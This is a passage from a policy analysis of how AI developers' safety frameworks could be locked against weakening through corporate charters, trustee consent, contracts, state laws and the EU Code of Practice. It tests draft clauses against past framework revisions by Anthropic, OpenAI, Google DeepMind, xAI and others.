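| The corporate charter | Shareholders, in court | The board and shareholders together | Disclosure, board approval, the duty to declare that safeguards are inadequate |
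| A right of consent | The trust or shareholder that holds it | The holder, or whoever can replace the holder | Approval of changes, including changes to the link between capability and safeguards |
| A contract with an outside party | The other party | Both parties together | The access that a reviewer needs for the link, or a monitor for the contingent pause |
| A statute | Usually an attorney general or regulator | The legislature, or a higher-ranking law | Disclosure, a minimum version of the link, the duty to declare |

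A company's charter ranks above anything its board adopts. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and amending a Delaware charter normally requires approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. The charter can require a larger majority. Shareholders can ask a court to stop the company from violating the charter, and since Anthropic's listing, a charity could buy shares to gain that right.

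Delaware's corporate statute gives companies broad power to amend their charters, so a court might not enforce a clause that forbade amendment altogether. The strongest realistic lock is a clause requiring a very large supermajority or the consent of a particular class of shares. Requiring only a simple majority would add little protection at Anthropic, where the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If charter amendments count as general matters, the founders and the board could pass one without any other investor's support.

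Mergers create a gap much like the two-step problem. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court held that shareholders who could vote on charter amendments that harmed their rights had no vote on a merger that took those rights away. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the charter also covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the shareholders' vote. A drafter should include those words.

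Charters suit rules that a judge can apply by reading documents. A judge can tell whether the board voted or the company published a redline, but would struggle to decide whether a filter contains the danger from a model. For the commitment to match safeguards to a model's capabilities, the charter should therefore require the company to appoint an outside reviewer and follow its decisions.

A right of consent lets a named holder, such as Anthropic's trust, refuse a change. It is most secure when written into the charter with a rule that nobody may remove it without the holder's agreement. The holder can stop the company from weakening any of the four commitments, but needs a separate right to sue if the company breaks one. A trust is a better holder than an ordinary shareholder, who might sell the shares to someone who wants a weaker framework.

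Contracts are easier to arrange but easier to undo. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." If a developer promises an evaluator that it will never weaken its framework, the two can agree to cancel that promise the next day. The developer can make this harder by giving the same promise to several parties with different interests, such as a customer, an insurer and a university.

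The other party must also have a reason to enforce the contract. An evaluator loses no money when a developer hides a revision, so it might win the case and receive almost nothing. The contract could specify a payment for each breach, but American courts usually refuse to enforce a sum that is a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the loss. A right to a court order compelling the developer to act would be more useful.

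Contracts work better for access. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that five developers have agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. The contingent pause would need similar agreements between its monitor and several rival developers, with a notice period long enough that none could expel the monitor during a pause.

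### What the state laws require

A statute differs from the other four because the company can't amend it or agree with anyone to waive it. It sets a minimum for the company's own promises. How much that protects depends on what the law requires a framework to contain and whether the company can lower its promises to that minimum.

| Law | What the framework must contain | Penalty for breaking it | Limit on weakening it |
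|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer's approach to ten topics | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Illinois, SB 315, framework duty from January 2028 | The same ten topics | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | None |
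| EU *Code of Practice* | Measurable risk levels, a safety margin and a rule for deciding whether to proceed | None of its own, but the breach may also violate the EU's AI Act | The framework must stay "at least state-of-the-art" |

The three state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Californian act, a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" each of ten topics. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

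The developer still chooses the content. If its framework says that staff will consider whether a dangerous model needs further safeguards, that sentence describes an approach to safeguards, and the developer can comply by holding a meeting and deciding that the model needs none. New York's requirement for detail makes an entry with so little detail harder to defend, but it doesn't set a standard of protection either.

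All three laws punish a developer that breaks its own framework, and in each state only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation. These protections help with commitments that outsiders can't check, such as a promise to test a model before using it internally.

Illinois will go further by requiring annual audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and reports any material deviation from the act's requirements, which include complying with the framework. The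 developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within thirty days.

An audit can confirm that a company kept its promises and still miss that it promised less than the year before. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as part of the baseline. An auditor should therefore start with the oldest text that applied during the year and account for each difference between it and the current text.

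None of the three laws forbids a developer from weakening its framework. The developer has to publish the new text with a justification, but it may do so after the change. A company that expects to break a commitment on Friday can amend it on Thursday, and California's penalty for breaking the original commitment would no longer apply. The company would still have to tell the truth about the change and cover each of the ten topics in some way.

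New York could close part of this gap without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the RAISE Act, lets a new state office consider further reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably require a redline and a list of changes under this provision, but it is much less clear that it could forbid a change.

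### The EU Code's test of acceptable risk

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes much closer to locking the link between capability and safeguards. A company that signs it may continue to develop, sell or use a model only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable models, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

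The company identifies the risks and works out how each could lead to harm. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with criteria it set in its framework. For most risks, those criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

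The comparison must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. In a hypothetical example, a cyber tier begins at 50% on a test, and a model scores 44%. If the company thinks better prompting could add ten points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier.

A company whose model fails the assessment must deal with the risk before proceeding, and where necessary must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. The same applies if the company can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. This conditional pause has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. In that respect it is stricter than the voluntary policy of Anthropic, which signed the Code in 2025.

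The company still writes its own criteria and could choose lenient ones, but it has to justify them. Before releasing a model, it must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate it. An official can therefore challenge the reasoning as well as the result, though the Code doesn't require the company to wait for approval before release.

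Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary and a company can withdraw, but the AI Act still obliges it to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to gain powers on 2 August 2026 to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum fine is far more than an American state can impose for a single violation.

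The requirement to remain "at least state-of-the-art" comes closer than anything else in these texts to forbidding a weaker framework. It would have little effect on a company that was ahead of the others, which could drop its extra commitments and still match the best of the rest. If the leading companies all weakened the same commitment, they could also argue about whether the state of the art had moved.

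### The incentive to promise less

Punishing a company for breaking its own framework encourages it to keep its promises, but also to promise less. Suppose a developer promises to retest its models every three months and has a 10% chance of missing each deadline. It can expect 0.4 breaches a year. If it instead promises a test every six months and has a 2% chance of missing each deadline, it can expect 0.04. The weaker promise cuts its legal exposure by 90%, even if staff keep testing every three months.

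A rival that never promised a schedule faces no legal risk for missing one. Vague wording also reduces the risk, because an attorney general would find it hard to prove that a company had failed to "consider" something. The company's lawyers will notice before its safety staff do that specific promises carry more legal risk, and they will probably be right.

The fines are too small to explain a major retreat. A fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the Californian law covers. The amount also depends on how serious the violation is, so a company might pay very little for running a test three days late. But a company found to have broken its safety rules could be hurt much more by losing customers and being sued by shareholders.

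Zhu's figures don't show that the incentive has affected companies' revisions. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in the six revisions that companies finished before California's law took effect, and 72% in the six they finished afterwards. Twelve revisions are too few to rule out an effect. Companies also knew the law was coming and may have prepared for it in the earlier revisions.

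A more suggestive case is Microsoft's decision to review its framework yearly instead of every six months, which it attributed to its regulatory obligations. California and the EU Code both require a review at least once a year. Microsoft could have kept its six-month schedule under both, but the legal minimum gave it a convenient reason to review less often.

A ban on weakening commitments would give companies a stronger incentive to promise little, because they could never withdraw a promise. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting minimum content themselves, as the EU Code does in part. They could also provide that a weaker rule doesn't apply to models already in training. A company could still correct its framework, but it couldn't weaken a rule to excuse what it was about to do with one of those models.

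Another approach is to punish companies for lying about a breach, but not for the breach itself. Anthropic leans this way in its proposal for a federal law. The proposal's summary calls for a law against lying about compliance with a framework, but doesn't mention a penalty for failing to comply. Companies could then make ambitious promises more safely, but they could also break them openly without penalty. That might be reasonable for a costly commitment such as a pause. It makes less sense for a duty to publish, which a company can always keep.

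### Anthropic's two frameworks

A developer can also write two documents so that it doesn't have to choose between a strong promise and a low legal risk. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, to meet the requirements of California and other regulators. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

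A good argument for this arrangement is that Anthropic would probably delete the most ambitious sentences in its voluntary policy if every sentence exposed it to a fine. The legal document is also broader than the voluntary policy in at least one respect, since its capability tiers cover cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold.

The drawback is that readers may not know which promises the law protects. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that developers would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". As Anthropic divides its documents, that applies to the compliance framework, but most of the public argument about whether the company keeps its word has concerned the other document.

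A court might not accept the division. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy seems to fit that description. California's attorney general could argue that Anthropic has to comply with both. Even if that argument failed, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic could still defend a statement as reasonable and made in good faith, and a promise it later withdrew openly would be hard to call a lie.

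Anthropic, for example, moved its security audit commitments from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework when it issued version 3.0 in February 2026. The move may have strengthened them legally, because the attorney general can sue over a breach of that framework. But Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision never linked the old commitments to their new location, so someone reading only that account could not have known where they went.

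The commitments that left the voluntary policy also became harder to track. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three texts from the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the company's account of what changed. The voluntary policy's rule on board approval no longer protects these commitments, because it covers only changes to that policy.

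A drafter should therefore lock the disclosure and approval rules for every document in which the company makes safety commitments, and put the lock in the charter, which ranks above those documents. The company could keep its two frameworks, but it would have to show which commitments are in each. Moving a commitment from one to the other would require the same list, vote and consent as any other change.

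### The threat from Washington

Companies cannot amend the state laws, but Congress can override them. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it, according to CSIS. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework overriding existing and future state laws.

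An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit is the larger threat. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. It also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a government contract could exempt one company from some of its minimum requirements.

Some federal policy has moved away from deregulation. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its cyber abilities, the White House considered requiring a government review before release, but the order it issued in June made such reviews voluntary. The federal law that Amodei was still calling for on 30 November would bind every American developer to both the link and the conditional pause, so a company would have less need to lock its own version.

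A weaker federal law may be more likely. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. If Congress also starts from what companies already do, every commitment companies drop now makes a strong federal law a little less likely.

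A drafter can protect the company's disclosure duties against preemption by copying them into the charter:

> The company continues to perform the duties in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, as that section stood on 1 January 2026, even if the section is repealed or no longer applies. If a later law requires more, the company follows the later law. This clause does not require the company to do anything the law forbids.

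A company can normally still choose to do what a state law required after that law is overridden. The clause would not preserve the attorney general's power to sue, so shareholders or the trust would have to enforce the clause.

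## Testing a draft against revisions that were made

A drafter who has chosen the clauses and where to write them should test them before making them permanent. Companies have revised their frameworks many times, so the drafter can take past revisions and work out what would have happened if the clauses had applied.

### How to run the test

The drafter needs the old and new wording of each revision, which Zhu has published for most of the twelve frameworks. Before looking at the clauses, the drafter decides whether a change was harmful or useful, because it is tempting to call a change harmful once a clause has stopped it. The drafter then supposes that the company adopted these four clauses the day before the revision:

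| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish every revision with a redline and a list of all material changes, saying which are weaker |
| Approval | Get a board vote for every change, and the trust's consent for every weakening |
| Capability and safeguards | Protect more dangerous models more strongly, for every catastrophic harm it has reason to expect |
| Duty to declare | Stop when it can't show that its protection is adequate, or declare publicly that it is going ahead |

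The contingent pause is not in the test because it would stay open to amendment while the company tries it out.

Each change then gets one of four marks:

- *blocked*: a locked clause keeps the old protection, or something close to it, in force;
- *exposed*: the change goes ahead, but readers learn that a commitment has become weaker;
- *allowed*: the change goes ahead and nobody has much reason to object;
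- *evaded*: the change leaves the wording of a locked clause alone but defeats its purpose.

The marks assume that the trustees consent to every change. This assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the other clauses would achieve without the trustees' help. For companies without a trust, the test assumes an independent body with the same powers.

### The revisions to choose from

Zhu's counts differ greatly from one company to another.

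| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
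| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Almost any lock would look good if tested only against the worst changes. The eight changes below, drawn from seven revisions, include three that look like sensible updates based on what developers had learned.

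| Change | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: autonomous replication leads to more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Useful | Exposed |
| OpenAI, April 2025: the promise of access for outside researchers and governments disappears | Harmful | Exposed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: the AI research threshold covers only models that have already sped up research | Harmful | Evaded |
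| Anthropic, February 2026: the promise to pause shrinks to two situations that depend on rivals | Harmful | Blocked |
| Anthropic, February 2026: the list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards disappears | Harmful | Blocked |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: 21 of 27 changes add or strengthen a commitment | Useful | Allowed |
| xAI, June 2026: a general test of risk replaces a numerical limit on lying | Harmful | Exposed |
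| Anthropic, July 2026: fewer employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports | Useful | Exposed |

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic could have deleted its old promise to pause if the trustees had consented, but the duty to declare would still have required it to stop, or say publicly that it was going ahead, whenever it couldn't show that its protection was adequate. The block is therefore modest, because it preserves the default but not the pause itself. GovAI suggested a similar measure when it reviewed the rewrite. It thought Anthropic could have promised, with fairly little sacrifice, that its board would sign off before the company deployed models above a certain level of capability.

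The list of capabilities is a clearer case. Cyberattacks were the only entry, and Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the capabilities on the list "could pose serious risks", so it had reason to expect serious harm from them. Under the clause on capability and safeguards, Anthropic could have dropped the list only by setting proper cyber thresholds. It would then have had those thresholds when Mythos Preview arrived two months later.

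Most of the other changes in the rewrite would have gone ahead, but readers would have known about them. Anthropic's account left 58 of the 86 changes unclear. Version 2.2 already required the company to record "any differences" in a changelog, yet the entry it wrote for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link to a blog post. Under the disclosure clause, Anthropic would have had to account for each of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced from the old text.

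Two promises missing from version 3.0 show what such a list would add. Version 2.2 said that Anthropic would delete a model's weights if it could not secure them by other means, and that it would notify the US government when a model needed more than baseline protection. Anthropic's announcement covered the removal of the first promise only as part of a general retreat from commitments it considered unrealistic.

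The approval clause could also overload the trustees. For the rewrite, they would have had to consider 56 weakenings, or four a day if they received only the minimum fourteen days' notice. They might have started approving changes in batches without reading them closely. A drafter could let the trustees extend the notice period when a revision contains more than, say, twenty weakenings.

### Changes that readers would have learned about

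In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised that when it released models, it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to them. In the 2025 version, Zhu found only a clause that lets OpenAI use third-party evaluators at its discretion. None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this change. Mowshowitz warned at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the changelog was incomplete.

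Under the disclosure clause, OpenAI would have had to list the loss of access as a weakening. The researchers and officials affected could then have complained, but OpenAI could still have gone ahead. The clause on capability and safeguards guarantees full access for one outside reviewer, but not for governments or independent researchers. A drafter who wants wider access would need to write a separate commitment.

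xAI's four unexplained revisions included 23 strengthenings as well as 43 weakenings. The company therefore kept quiet about its improvements too, which suggests that it may simply not have bothered to write changelogs. Readers still had no easy way to learn that in August 2025 xAI had weakened its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, or that in June 2026 it had dropped its numerical limit on how often a model may lie.

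The draft would not have preserved that limit, because the clause on capability and safeguards covers what a model can do, and the limit concerned how a model tends to behave. But the disclosure clause would have required xAI to tell readers that the number was gone. xAI has never published a changelog, so this clause would have improved on existing practice more there than at any other company in the table, though xAI may also be the least likely to adopt it.

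### A hole in the draft

The draft clause lets a company redefine its capability levels, so it would have allowed Google DeepMind to remove the words "can or" from its threshold for AI research. The outside reviewer could not have helped, because under the new definition a model that nobody has used yet has not reached the threshold.

One more sentence in the clause would repair this:

> Each level describes what a model could do, in terms that the company can test before it uses the model.

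Google DeepMind could not then have removed the words "can or". It could still have dropped its example of a twofold speed-up, but would have had to list that as a weakening. In its actual announcement, the company did not clearly identify any of the revision's 17 weakenings, which included replacing three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and making updates to safety cases optional.

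A second gap is harder to fix because the clause applies only to catastrophic harm, and companies disagree about what that includes. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI could have argued that the clause did not apply because manipulation is not a catastrophe. Thirteen months later, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet European requirements, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation. No wording can settle every dispute of this kind, so the outside reviewer should decide which harms count.

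### Whether useful changes would have survived

The draft would have allowed Anthropic's decision about autonomous replication, because it lets a company redefine its thresholds. The new definition would not have applied to models already in training unless the reviewer agreed. This limit would have had little effect in October 2024, when none of Anthropic's models needed the stronger safeguards.

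The July 2026 change is harder to judge. Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the others a minimally redacted version. It explained that some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. That is a good reason, but fewer people can now notice a misleading redaction. The trustees could reasonably have asked who chooses the employees who receive the complete reports.

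Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision was the best announced of the eight that came with an account of the changes. The company clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings. Under the approval clause, the 21 improvements would have needed only a board vote, and the trustees would have considered the six weakenings separately. The company could have adopted the improvements first, unless some of them depended on a weakening.

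### Counting both kinds of error

A draft can fail by letting a harmful change through or by stopping a useful one. The table counts both errors for several versions of the draft. Except where noted, it assumes the trustees consent to everything.

| Version of the draft | Harmful changes let through (of 5) | Useful changes stopped (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 0 |
| As written, but the trustees refuse every weakening | 0 | 2 |
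| Without the duty to declare | 4 | 0 |
| With capability thresholds and numerical limits locked too | 1 | 1 |
| With the added sentence about testing before use | 2 | 0 |

The trustees matter more than any of the changes to the draft's wording. If they approve everything, the draft lets three harmful revisions through, and if they refuse every weakening, it blocks two useful ones. Trustees who could tell harmful revisions from useful ones would avoid both errors. A drafter may therefore gain more from improving how the company chooses and advises its trustees than from another month of work on the clauses.

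Removing the duty to declare lets through one more harmful change, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. But whether the withdrawal was harmful is disputed, since GovAI's researchers came to support the rewrite. If the withdrawal was useful, the draft wrongly stops one of four useful changes, and removing the duty fixes that. The test can't settle whether the duty is worth having, because the answer depends on this one case and on what the drafter already thinks about pauses.

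Locking the thresholds would stop two more harmful changes and only one useful one, but that count overstates the benefit. One of the two harmful changes is xAI's change to its limit on lying, which the company had already declined to apply to one of its models. The sample also contains only one useful change to a threshold. Zhu recorded 69 material changes to thresholds and triggers, and a lock would have prevented the sensible corrections among them too. The added sentence addresses the worst part of Google DeepMind's change and still lets companies make those corrections.

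The table doesn't include the benefit of the disclosure clause, because a change that the clause exposes still counts as let through. That benefit depends on what readers do with the information, which can't be determined from old documents.

### What companies would have promised instead

The test assumes, probably wrongly, that each company would have written the same framework if it had known that parts of it were permanent. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. In 2023 he already doubted that companies could protect their models against state attackers in time. He still thought it was good to begin by agreeing that such protection was desirable and to "figure something out" later, which works only if the company can change its promise.

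A weaker promise that lasts can still be better than a strong one that doesn't. Suppose a strong promise provides 10 units of protection, but there is a 60% chance that the company will soon weaken it to 2. Its expected value is then

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

A lock is worthwhile if the company would respond with a promise worth more than 5.2. If there is also a 20% chance that the company would publish no framework, the locked promise has to be worth more than 6.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that a drafter can accept a much weaker promise in return for a lock.

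Some commitments are so weak that making them unamendable would achieve nothing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) argues that OpenAI's framework leaves every protective practice optional. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical threshold. Making that text unamendable in 2025 would mostly have protected OpenAI's own discretion.

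The effect probably differs between the four clauses. Publishing a redline takes little work, so few companies would have refused to promise it in 2023, although some might have worded their other commitments more vaguely. A permanent promise to pause might never have appeared, so the result for Anthropic's pause is the least reliable in the test. A drafter can check this directly by asking the staff who write the framework for two versions, one that the company can amend and one that it can't. If the second version is much weaker, the lock has a larger downside than the table of errors suggests.

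### Limits of the test

The eight changes are a very small sample, and not a random one. Even if the sample were random, blocking two of five harmful changes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 77%. One person also judged which changes were harmful. Reasonable people could disagree about the pause, autonomous replication and the Risk Reports, and changing any of these judgements would noticeably alter the counts.

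Short quotations can also mislead. Zhu compares Anthropic's original promise to pause with a 2024 passage that says only that the company will "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and counts this as an unannounced weakening. But the same section of version 2.2 also says that Anthropic will pause training if a new model is too capable for its current security. The changelog entries for 2025 do not mention adding that sentence, so it was probably there in 2024 too. Someone who read only the quoted passages would conclude that the promise to pause had disappeared sixteen months before it did. The drafter should therefore read both versions in full before marking a change. This check matters most for the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI results, which rest mainly on the passages that Zhu quotes.

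A drafter who rewrites a clause to fit these eight changes will get a better result when testing it on them again. The added sentence about testing before use should therefore be checked against revisions that weren't used to write it. Zhu's collection contains hundreds of other changes.
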